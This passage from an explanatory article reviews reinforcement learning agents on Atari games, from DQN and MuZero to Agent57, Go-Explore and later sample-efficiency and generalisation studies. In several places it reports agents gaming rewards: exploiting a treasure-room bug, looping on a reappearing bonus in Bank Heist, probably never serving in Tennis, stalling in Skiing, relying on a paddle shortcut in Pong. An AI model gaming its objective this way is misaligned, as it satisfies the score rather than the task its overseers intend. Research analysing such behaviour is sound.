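MuZero has not beaten the human record, but the 84% and 91% figures compare its average score with a person's best game. If the holder of the 290,090 record played 1,000 games and their scores followed the exponential pattern used earlier, their best game would be about 7.5 times their average. Their average would then be about 39,000 points, which is below Agent57's and far below MuZero's. A skilled player's scores may vary less, so the average could be higher. Still, MuZero probably plays a typical game better than the record holder did, even though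 Toromanoff and colleagues would not call it superhuman.

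## Trained agents across 57 games

Researchers took five years to close the gap to the human tester. In 2015, DQN reached the 75% line in 29 of 49 games. By late 2019, the best agents beat the tester in 51 or 52 of 57 games, and in March 2020 Agent57 did so in all of them. Each agent name refers to a learning method with fixed settings, which researchers used to train a separate network from scratch for every game.

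### How DQN learns

DQN's network takes in the last four frames and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates how many discounted points the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves.

Nobody gives the agent the correct Q-values, so it has to work them out from its own later estimates. After each action, it receives a reward, sees the next screen and calculates a target:

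target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Training then moves the old estimate a little towards the target. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left in Breakout is 3.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick worth one point, and the highest Q-value on the next screen is 2.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475, so the estimate for moving left goes up slightly. Over millions of these corrections, the estimates for earlier moves gradually come to include the points from the bricks they helped to break.

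Large networks tend to become unstable when they learn this way, and DQN's developers used two techniques to prevent it. The first, called experience replay, stores the agent's experiences and trains the network on a random sample of them. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so learning from them in order would fit the network to whatever is happening at the moment. The second calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, because otherwise every correction would also shift the target. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN did much worse without experience replay.

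DQN beat the earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. Kumaran and Hassabis call such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted", though DQN doesn't look ahead when it plays. A ball behind the wall earns points quickly, and the learning rule passes that value back to the moves that open the tunnel.

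The same rule explains why DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. If an agent never finds a reward, every target stays close to zero, and the agent learns nothing about which moves would bring it closer to a reward.

### Planning with a learned model

MuZero looks ahead before it moves, searching in a learned model of the game instead of in the emulator.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes a network with three parts. The first turns the last 32 frames and actions into a block of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which actions look promising and how many discounted points will follow.

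By chaining these predictions, MuZero can compare sequences of moves that it hasn't made. Suppose it considers two short routes in Ms. Pac-Man (the numbers are invented). Going left should earn 10 points, then nothing, and end in a position worth 40. Going right should earn nothing, then 200 points for a ghost, and end in a position worth 5. With MuZero's γ of 0.997, the routes are worth

left: 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 40 = 49.8

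right: 0 + 0.997 × 200 + 0.997² × 5 = 204.4

The search spends most of its 50 tries on routes that look good so far, and MuZero favours the move it explored most.

During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead in games it has already played and learns from its errors. It compares its predicted rewards with the real ones, its estimates of future points with what it went on to score, and its predicted moves with the moves the search chose. Its hidden state doesn't have to resemble the screen, whereas earlier learned models often tried to predict every pixel of the next picture, including details that don't affect the score.

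Most of the benefit of search seems to come during training. A fully trained MuZero played well even when it tried only one continuation per move, and the gains from trying more levelled off at around 100. When the researchers trained a version on Ms. Pac-Man with a learning rule like DQN's and no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The search finds better moves than the network would have picked, and the network then learns to pick them without searching.

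Planning did not help in games where the agent rarely or never found a reward. MuZero fell short of the tester in six games:

| Game | Random play | Tester | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |

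MuZero's result in Tennis is also somewhat suspect. It averaged exactly 0.00, which counts as 153% because the human tester lost by about eight points. An agent can score zero by never serving, and MuZero probably did. When it took over in the middle of a person's game, it lost by 2.3 points on average. So one of its 51 wins over the tester may come from never serving.

### Agent57 and the hardest games

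Agent57 builds on two earlier DeepMind agents. R2D2 has a recurrent network, which carries information from one decision to the next, so the agent can remember more than the last few frames. Never Give Up (NGU) adds rewards for novelty to keep the agent exploring when it scores no points.

NGU judges novelty in two ways. It compares the current screen with those it has stored from the same episode, so that wandering back and forth soon stops paying. It also keeps a slower measure of how unfamiliar the screen is over the whole of training. According to *Agent57*, the rewards combine as follows:

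novelty reward = novelty within the episode × lifetime novelty (kept between 1 and 5)

total reward = game points + β × novelty reward

The agent tries only to score points when β is zero, and explores more as β rises. NGU learned 32 styles of play at once, each with its own β and γ, but practised them all equally, even though some games need far more exploration than others.

Agent57 chooses among the 32 styles by mostly using those that have recently scored well and occasionally trying the others. In Gravitar and Crazy Climber, it began with exploratory styles and later moved to ones with a higher γ, which give more weight to distant rewards. In Skiing, it soon settled on a very high γ.

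Skiing shows why γ matters. The player skis downhill through gates, and the only reward is a penalty at the end that grows with the time taken, plus five seconds for every missed gate. At 15 decisions per second and a γ of 0.997, a penalty one minute away counts for 7% of its size, and a penalty five minutes away counts for about a millionth. An agent trained this way gains by delaying the finish, which is probably why MuZero and R2D2, which both use this γ, did much worse than random play. With γ at 0.9999, the highest value Agent57 can choose, the two penalties keep 91% and 64% of their size, so the agent no longer gains by delaying.

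R2D2 outscored the human tester in Skiing with the discount factor γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games and lowered its overall performance.

Agent57 also learns the value of points and the value of novelty in separate networks. Separating them solved a problem in Surround, where each player leaves a trail and tries to trap the other. Trapping the opponent earns a point but restarts the round, so an agent rewarded for novelty does better by wandering. NGU used a single network, which could not represent both values well, and it played no better than at random. When NGU was given separate networks, its score was nearly perfect.

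The last change doubled the length of the sequences the recurrent network learns from, which mainly helped in Solaris. In experiments on ten hard games, Agent57 needed all of these changes to beat the tester consistently.

Across the full set, however, a version of R2D2 that could choose among values of γ passed the human tester in 54 games without novelty rewards. Passing the tester in all 57 also took novelty rewards and separate networks, but Agent57, which has both, had a lower median score than the R2D2 version.

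Some of Agent57's wins were narrow, with the lowest 5% of its results below 117% on a scale where the human tester's score is 100%. Skiing was the last game in which it beat the tester, after 78 billion frames of practice. This was partly because the tester was unusually good at Skiing, scoring −4,337 when the best possible score is −3,272.

### Four explanations for low scores

In 2019, when their own agent's median was only 3% of the human record, Toromanoff and colleagues gave four explanations for why agents were still so far behind people. Each came with an example:

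- **Clipped rewards.** In Bowling, their agents avoided strikes and spares. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, knocking pins down one at a time earned more.
- **Weak exploration.** In Kangaroo, the agent found easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the next one.
- **Missing everyday knowledge.** In River Raid, the player flies a plane that can either shoot a fuel container for immediate points or fly over it to refuel. A person knows that planes need fuel. The agent shot the containers and soon ran out.
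- **Endless small rewards.** In Bank Heist, the agent discovered that a bonus reappears whenever it changes level. It collected the same bonus again and again until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

Later scores in these four games suggest which problems were solved. Ape-X, an agent from 2018, collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

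| Game | Tester | Ape-X | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 161 | 18 | 220 | 260 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,416 | 14,131 | 16,764 |
| River Raid | 17,118 | 63,864 | 45,632 | 323,417 |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 1,716 | 24,236 | 1,279 |

The case is clearest for clipped rewards. R2D2 and MuZero don't clip. They shrink large values with a formula that keeps them in order:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x)

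With this formula, a reward of 300 counts about 40 times as much as a reward of 1, whereas clipping would make the two equal. Both agents beat the tester in Bowling, as did Agent57 and its successor, MEME. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports average Bowling scores of 240 for Agent57 and 262 for MEME, out of a maximum of 300.

The explanation was probably incomplete for Kangaroo. R2D2 and MuZero have no novelty rewards, yet they scored about five times as much as the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues suspected that clipping had made the problem worse by shrinking any bonus for reaching a new level. The later scores are consistent with this, although these agents also had far more practice.

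MuZero must have learned to refuel in River Raid, because its plane could not otherwise have stayed in the air long enough to score 323,417 points. But it had to discover through practice what a person understands before starting the game, and any agent new to the game still starts without that knowledge.

Better methods have made it possible for agents to escape the loop in Bank Heist, but they may still fail to do so. MuZero appears to have got stuck in much the same way as the earlier agents, scoring 1,279 points, although this is 171% of the human level. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports an average score of 87,793 ± 104,612 for MEME. The spread is larger than the average, which means that some training runs ended with enormous scores and others with small ones.

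### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and pits. An agent may need hundreds of exact moves to get from one reward to the next. A standard search method run in the emulator scored zero. By 2018, the best agents with novelty rewards (bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states) averaged about 11,500 points, while a human expert averaged 34,900.

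In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued that novelty rewards have two weaknesses. First, an agent uses up the novelty of a place by visiting it, so if it leaves an area half-explored and forgets the way back, no novelty reward draws it there again. Second, agents keep making random moves while they return to a promising place. If 1% of moves are random, an agent has only a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without a random move, and a single wrong step in this game can be fatal.

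Go-Explore, the method they developed at Uber, avoids both problems by keeping a list of the places it has reached. It shrinks each frame to a grey picture 11 dots wide and 8 high, and treats frames that look the same at that size as one place. For every place, it stores the moves that led there and a saved state of the game. Then it repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a place from the list, favouring those that seem likely to lead somewhere new.
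2. Restore the saved state, which brings the game back to that place instantly.
3. Make up to 100 random moves, usually repeating the previous one so that the character keeps going in one direction.
4. Add any new places to the list, and replace the stored route to an old place if the new one scores more points or is shorter.

This stage uses no neural network. It cleared the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. The researchers removed the routes that used the bug.

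The result so far is a list of moves that sticky actions would ruin. A second stage therefore trains a network to play the game from the screen, with randomness switched on. The network starts near the end of a stored route and practises until it scores at least as well as the route does from there. Then it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It doesn't have to copy the route, and often finds a better one. This worked in only 40% of attempts with one route to learn from, but in all five attempts with ten.

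In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) improved Go-Explore and tested it with sticky actions on eleven games, including all six in which MuZero had scored below the human tester. The trained networks beat the tester in all eleven, but only narrowly in Pitfall!, by 6,954 points to 6,463.

Another version, for Montezuma's Revenge, used some knowledge of the game. It defined places by the room, the level, the character's position and the keys he was holding, instead of by shrunken pictures. The final network still played from the screen.

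| Player | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Tester | 4,753 |
| Best earlier agent with sticky actions | 11,618 |
| Human expert, average | 34,900 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game, no saved states | 97,728 |
| Human record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

Whether Go-Explore is superhuman depends on the version. The version without knowledge of the game beat the expert but scored less than 4% of the human record. The version with that knowledge averaged more than the record, even though comparing an average with a best score favours the human. A time limit of just under two hours held the agents back. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points in games equivalent to 58 hours of play.

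Go-Explore's use of saved states started a debate about what training should allow. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that if we only want a reliable player at the end, it doesn't matter how it learned. Engineers already train most robots in simulators, where they can save and restore states at any time. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that other problems have to be learned under realistic conditions throughout, and propose separate tests for each kind of problem.

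Toromanoff and colleagues disagree and require the same conditions in training and testing, which they consider closer to real tasks. The version in the table that scored 97,728 partly answers their objection. It faced randomness from the start and had no saved states, so it learned to walk back to the places on its list. This shows that the basic idea works without restoring the game, but that version had knowledge of the game, so its score doesn't show how well Go-Explore would do with neither saved states nor that knowledge.

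The argument matters most for claims about learning. Go-Explore's final network plays under the same rules as any other agent, so its score fairly measures how well it plays. But the score isn't evidence that the agent could have explored the temple as a person does, by starting again from the entrance after every failed game.

Ecoffet and colleagues raise a similar objection to Agent57, which appeared shortly before their paper. Agent57 learned without saved states, but DeepMind tested it without sticky actions, and Ecoffet and colleagues consider that test too easy. Neither project beat the human tester in every game under the strictest conditions. Go-Explore's first stage found routes that outscored the tester in all 55 games tried. The researchers ran the second stage, which trains a network, on only the eleven hard games, because it takes a lot of computation and other agents could already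 play the rest.

### How many human records have fallen

Agents have beaten fewer than half of the human records. Fan and Xiao's GDI method beat 22 in 2022. Learnable Behavior Control (LBC), which also learns to choose among styles of exploration, beat 24 in 2023.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mean score of 11,236% for the agent LBC, on a scale where the human tester's score is 100%. The human records average about 123,000% on the same scale. When the human record is set to 100% instead, LBC's mean is 76.67%, and no agent had reached 80%.

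LBC's average across the 57 games is about three quarters of the way to the record, but its result in a typical game may be quite different. The average caps each game's score at 200%, which still allows very uneven results. An agent that scored 200% in 19 games and 15% in the other 38 would have the same mean.

MuZero's scores in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* show how unevenly one agent can perform across games. The records for every game except Montezuma's Revenge come from Toromanoff and colleagues' list.

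| Game | MuZero | Human record | On the tester's scale | On the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 143,972 | 8,647 | 27,665% | 1,706% |
| Star Gunner | 549,272 | 77,400 | 5,723% | 715% |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 118% | 100% |
| Bowling | 260 | 300 | 172% | 86% |
| River Raid | 323,417 | about 1,000,000 | 2,041% | 32% |
| Private Eye | 15,300 | 101,800 | 22% | 15% |
| Asteroids | 678,559 | 10,506,650 | 1,452% | 6% |
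| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 1.2 million | 0% | 0% |

MuZero seems much better at Asteroids than at Bowling on the tester's scale, but much worse on the record scale. Its low Asteroids figure on the record scale may be a poor measure of skill, because its games stopped after 30 minutes. At the same scoring rate, it would pass the record in about eight hours if it could stay alive that long. More time would not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero never learned to score.

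Agents do well at shooting games such as Assault because these games reward fast, accurate play and give points constantly. MuZero's worst results are mostly in games that require a long series of correct decisions before the first reward, or that punish a mistake much later. An average over 57 games or a count of records doesn't show this pattern.

### A learning rule found by machine

Since 2023, much Atari research has focused on better ways of learning instead of higher scores. The best-known recent result is a learning rule found by a computer, not written by people, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2025.

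People designed DQN's learning rule, including the formula for its targets. Oh and colleagues replaced such a formula with a second neural network, which determines how the agent changes its predictions after each experience. They trained many agents on Atari games with this rule. A program repeatedly calculated which small changes to the rule would have improved the agents' scores and adjusted it. The researchers designed the framework for these adjustments.

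*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that agents trained with the resulting rule, Disco57, had an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, or 1,386% on the tester's scale. They scored higher than agents trained with the human-designed rules in the comparison.

MuZero's published scores from 2019 are higher than Oh and colleagues' result on the full set of games, with an interquartile mean of about 2,570%. But MuZero had trained for 20 billion frames per game, a hundred times the usual amount. Oh and colleagues were comparing learning rules, and that comparison only makes sense when the agents have had similar amounts of training.

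The interquartile mean also leaves out the lowest quarter of the results. MuZero's six failures therefore don't affect its score of 2,570%, and an agent could fail in 14 of the 57 games without lowering its average. For the same reason, Disco57's score doesn't show whether a machine-made rule works on games like Montezuma's Revenge.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers developed Disco57 on the same 57 games, according to *disco rl*, Google DeepMind's web page for the project. Each new agent started from scratch but used a rule already adjusted to suit those games. Bellemare and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2012 by setting aside games for tuning. Tests the rule had not been trained on give better evidence of generality, and it also did well on one of these, the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, a version developed on a wider range of tasks, performed even better.

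*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) returns to the games where progress was slowest. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns reusable sequences of behaviour called options. The researchers tested it on the ten hard games from *Agent57*, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. They used sticky actions and all 18 joystick inputs, gave the agent no signal for lost lives, and trained it five times on each game, for 200 million frames each time. Agent57 had needed up to 78 billion frames and easier conditions to outscore the human tester in the same ten games.

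## Practice time and changed games

Agent57 practised Skiing for 78 billion frames before it outscored the human tester, who had about two hours of practice. At the normal 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames is 41 years of continuous play.

An agent's final score measures how well it plays after training, but not how much practice it needed or whether it would cope if someone changed the game. If two people reach the same score at Skiing, one in an afternoon and the other in ten years, most of us would expect the first to do better at a new game.

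### From frames to hours

Researchers call an agent sample-efficient if it needs little play to reach a given score. An hour at normal speed is 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 frames, so

hours of play = frames / 216,000

| Player | Frames per game | Time at normal speed | Compared with the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | about 432,000 | 2 hours | 1 |
| DQN, 2015 | 200 million | 926 hours (38 days) | 463 times |
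| MEME, 2022, to pass the tester in all 57 games | 390 million | 1,806 hours (75 days) | 903 times |
| MuZero, 2019 | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 46,000 times |
| Agent57, 2020, to pass the tester in Skiing | 78 billion | 41 years | 181,000 times |

The last column somewhat overstates the difference. The tester could keep improving during the scored games, which lasted up to 100 minutes in all, while DQN's network was fixed during its test. Counting those games as practice would lower DQN's figure to about 250. But DQN also trained on each stored frame about eight times, which a person cannot do.

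Higher scores do not always require more practice. Agent57 reached the tester's scores in the last games where agents had fallen short, using 390 times as much play as DQN. MEME later achieved the same result with 1/200 of Agent57's play.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, used the game Frostbite to argue that DQN learned very differently from people. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and must get inside before time runs out. DQN finished its training with less than 10% of the tester's score. A successor that chose more carefully which memories to study did much better, but slowly:

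| Practice at Frostbite | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| None (random play) | 1.5% |
| 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| 116 hours | 19% |
| 231 hours | 46% |
| 924 hours | 83% |

After as much practice as the tester had, the successor played hardly better than random. MuZero later averaged about 631,000 points in Frostbite, against the tester's 4,335, but it had even more practice than the successor.

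### Two hours per game

Atari 100k, the short test from 2020, removes most of the difference in playing time. An agent may make 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames, for a total of an hour and 51 minutes. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as ones that don't require advanced exploration or memory. They exclude Montezuma's Revenge but include Private Eye, another game with rare rewards.

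With so little play, an agent has to learn more from each experience. DQN adjusts its network once every four decisions. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an agent from 2023, makes eight adjustments per decision at its best setting, 32 times as many. A network trained this often on a small store of past play tends to fit it too closely and then has trouble learning anything new. BBF therefore regularly resets part of its network and retrains it on the stored games. Other agents learn a model of the game and do most of their practice in the simulation it produces.

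Repeated study can also inflate an agent's estimates. Suppose an action in one frame earns a point. The next frame looks nearly the same, so when the network raises its estimate for that action, it tends to raise the estimate for the same action in the next frame too. That higher number then goes into the target for the first frame. If the loop continues, the estimate approaches

reward / (1 − γ)

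With γ at 0.99, a single point can grow into an estimate of 100. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) breaks the loop with a simple rule: after a reward, the target may not use the action that has just earned it. The paper compares the resulting agent with earlier ones, on the scale where the tester scores 100%:

| Agent | Games above the tester (of 26) | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
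|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 2 | 35% | 19% | 18% |
| DrQ | 3 | 47% | 31% | 28% |
| DreamerV3 | 9 | 112% | 47% | 49% |
| STORM | 10 | 127% | 58% | 64% |
| DIAMOND | 11 | 146% | 37% | 64% |
| BBF | 12 | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| New agent, August 2026 | 14 | 180% | 105% | 107% |

The new agent has the highest median and interquartile mean, but BBF has a higher mean. The new agent leads BBF by only two points in interquartile mean, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that a lead of that size can easily come from luck. The table also leaves out EfficientZero V2, which searches ahead before every move, as MuZero does. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on this test in mid-2025.

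Feigenbaum and colleagues' agent, from November 2026, averages the estimates of five BBF networks so that their errors partly cancel. To save computing, the researchers adjusted the networks only twice per decision. At that setting, the interquartile mean was 96%, compared with 84% for ordinary BBF. A single network about as large as the five combined scored only 72%. The five-network agent saves practice but uses eight times as much computing as one BBF.

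These results weaken the argument from Frostbite considerably. In 2016, the better agents still scored close to random after two hours of play. After a similar amount of play, agents now do about as well as the tester in a typical game on this list.

Even the August agent scored below the tester in 12 of the 26 games. It is also unclear whether the agents and the tester had equal practice, because the test uses the later table of human scores, whose practice time is unknown. The agents have a further advantage not counted in their two hours, because researchers have spent years adjusting their methods on these same 26 games, and each new agent starts with settings that suit those games.

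### How fast people learn

Two members of Lake's team tried Frostbite after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. The other scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after at most twenty. Both had passed the tester's average of 4,335 within twenty minutes. The trial was informal, both players knew what argument their scores were meant to support, and single games are a noisy measure. Still, noise is unlikely to account for a difference as large as that between twenty minutes of practice and hundreds of hours.

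For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play Frostbite, Venture, Amidar and Star Gunner, and recorded how their scores rose. People learned to play well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, people got a better start if they had read the game's manual or briefly watched someone else play. The agents could learn only by playing.

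People also recognise much of what they see in a game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this helps. The researchers built a small platform game in the style of Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, enemies and a key. People given no instructions finished it in about two minutes. Other versions kept the same rules but changed the pictures. One replaced the ladders and spikes with plain coloured blocks, and another hid which parts of the screen were objects and which were background. A version that removed several kinds of cue at once took people more than 20 minutes.

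Replacing the familiar pictures with blocks slowed people less than hiding which things were objects. Knowing that a spike is sharp helps, but people depend more on general habits, such as investigating anything that stands out and expecting things that look alike to behave alike. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for novelty performed about equally well on most versions of the game because it started without any knowledge of objects such as ladders.

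Familiar pictures made people about ten times as fast in this game. That is a large part of their advantage over agents, but it can't simply be subtracted from the gap in Atari, because the researchers designed this game for the experiment. Even the people who took 20 minutes knew things that no redrawing could remove, for example that pressing the same key twice usually does the same thing.

### Does a lifetime count as practice?

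A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that DQN and people were not really doing the same task. An adult playing Frostbite has spent years solving related problems, while DQN starts from scratch. On this view, comparing a person's two hours of practice with DQN's 926 is misleading because it leaves out those years.

Lake and colleagues accepted the description but drew a different conclusion. They replied that people never start from scratch, and that machines meant to learn like people should not have to either. In their view, the interesting problem is how to bring earlier knowledge to a new task.

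A rough calculation shows how far the objection goes. A 30-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 waking hours. DQN's 926 hours are half a per cent of that, so on the reviewer's accounting DQN looks like a fast learner. Agent57's 361,000 hours of Skiing are twice the 30-year-old's whole waking life, and they taught it only to ski. The person can use the same 175,000 hours for the other 56 games and for everything else. (An hour of life is of course much richer than an hour of Skiing, and evolution prepared the person before any of those hours began.)

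Whether to count earlier experience as practice depends on the claim. An estimate of how long a person or agent will take to master the next game should count only the hours spent on that game. A comparison of learning methods has to give people and agents similar prior knowledge, which nobody has managed. Removing visual cues, as Dubey and colleagues did, only partly evens out that knowledge. Coding agents raise the same problem because they may need few game steps but start with whatever their language model has learned from text.

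### Moving the paddle

If people learn a game quickly because they work out what its objects do, they should also be able to handle small changes to the game. Several groups have tested whether trained agents can handle such changes.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained the standard method A3C on Breakout and then tested it on changed versions of the game without further training. One version moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. A person would hardly need to adjust to the raised paddle, but A3C's scores collapsed. The researchers' own method learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a wall, and kept playing reasonably well. It had a big advantage, because it received a list of the objects and their positions instead of having to find them in the picture.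 But A3C also did badly when it was given information about the objects, so the difficulty of finding them in the picture does not fully explain its failure.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked how large a change it takes to make an agent fail. They rebuilt Amidar, in which the player paints the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so they could edit the game at any moment of play. They distinguished situations an agent reaches by playing its own way, situations it could reach but normally doesn't, and situations the ordinary game never produces. The agent made poor decisions in situations only slightly different from its usual ones, even though the researchers had not chosen them to make it fail. Some of the edits, such as removing an enemy, should have made the game easier.

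DQN lost two thirds of its Ms. Pac-Man score when it took over in the middle of a person's game. This fits the same pattern, although only the starting point was new.

### Making the games easier

An agent may do worse in an altered game simply because the game is harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with this problem by making Atari games easier. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs, and offers over 200 variations of 33 games. In Freeway, the cars stop moving, so the chicken can walk straight across the road. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts disappear. In Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stay still.

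In one modified version of Pong, the computer's paddle stops moving whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task is still to hit the ball, but in the normal game the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to where the ball is. Earlier work by some of the researchers who made this version had found that agents learn to use this clue. They play almost perfectly until the paddle stops, and then they miss. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player.

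Delfosse and colleagues tested six standard learning methods, including DQN, on 17 games and about 30 variations of them. The agents had trained for the usual 200 million frames with sticky actions. All six lost a large part of their scores on the variations. IMPALA held up best but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people.

About 130 people took part, at least eight per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the easier version for 15 minutes. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and clearly in two more. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but raised the reward for robberies, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

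The comparison favours people. They always played the easier version last, so some of their improvement may be ordinary practice, and they could adapt during those 15 minutes while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They also started from lower scores in many games, which left more room to improve. But these advantages don't explain why an agent that has spent 38 days crossing a busy road should do worse when the cars stop. The experiment is good evidence that the agents' skill depended on details that have little to do with the task.

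Ms. Pac-Man is the exception that needs the most careful interpretation. Its new maze is not obviously a simplification, and human players also scored lower on it. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that players were tired, since their scores had already begun to fall before the maze changed, or that they had settled on a safe route that no longer existed. The agents' scores fell considerably more, but this game alone would not support the claim in the paper's title.

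The title also overstates the results. The researchers define intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks, but an agent can adapt less well than an online volunteer and still play the changed game better. IMPALA's scores fell in the variations, yet its typical score was still higher than the human tester's.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture coped better with some changes. New colours made almost no difference to them. One type, which chooses its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But most agents that receive object lists also did much worse when the researchers changed how a game worked.

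### Good players with poor models

Agents that learn a model of the game might seem less likely to rely on such shortcuts, because a model has to represent the ball to predict what happens in Pong. Lu and colleagues tested how good these models are.

Lu and colleagues retrained five agents on Pong with the two-hour budget of Atari 100k. Each agent repeatedly plays the real game for a while, updates its model of the game with what happened, and practises inside the model. After training, they froze each model and trained a new player inside it from scratch, using the agent's own learning method. The new player never saw the real game until its test. If the model were a good copy of Pong, the new player should have done about as well as the original agent.

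| Agent | Original agent in real Pong | New player trained only in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong, the worst possible score is −21. Simulus won almost every point against the computer opponent, but a new player trained in its model lost by about 12. Lu and colleagues tested four agents on all 26 games, and players trained in those agents' models did worse than the agents themselves in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent.

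Lu and colleagues found the reason by connecting each model to a separate program that already played real Pong and watching the game the model generated. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and in STORM's model the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls. When the original agents played in their own models, the pictures looked consistent, because each agent had learned alongside its model and rarely did anything that would expose the errors.

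Lu and colleagues suspect that a model can help an agent learn as long as it is roughly right about situations close to those the agent is currently meeting, because further play keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the agents went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts, and so did TWISTER, though less so. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results went up and down, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

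Part of the problem is that the ball is so small that a model can leave it out and still get nearly every pixel right. When Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors around the ball, players trained inside four of the five models improved, but none came close to 21. Those trained inside DIAMOND improved from −9.6 to −1.0 in a separate set of trials.

Even with one training run per agent, drops of 15 to 40 points in all five are too large and consistent to be luck. The original agents are no worse at Pong, but the drops show that playing so well after two hours does not prove an agent has understood how the game works.

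### Training on more than one game

Most of these experiments are open to the same objection, that the researchers trained each agent on a single, unchanging game and then faulted it for relying on something that had never changed. In ordinary Pong, the computer's paddle is a reliable guide to the ball's position. The agent could not have learned from that game alone that the ball matters and the paddle doesn't, which a person knows from experience outside the game.

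More varied training helps, as it should if that is right. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a program generates endless new levels. Agents that trained on a small number of levels did much worse on levels they hadn't seen. The difference shrank as the number of training levels grew, although in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close it. People need far fewer, so varied training narrows the gap between familiar and new levels partly by widening the gap between how much agents and people practice.

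Better methods also help. The agent from August 2026 that led BBF by two points also trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. On unseen levels it averaged 40% of the way up the scale, compared with 33% for PPO, the usual baseline. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN on the alternative modes that many Atari cartridges contain. Standard techniques to prevent overfitting, which Atari researchers had mostly neglected, made DQN's skills carry over better to a new mode and helped it learn that mode faster when training resumed.

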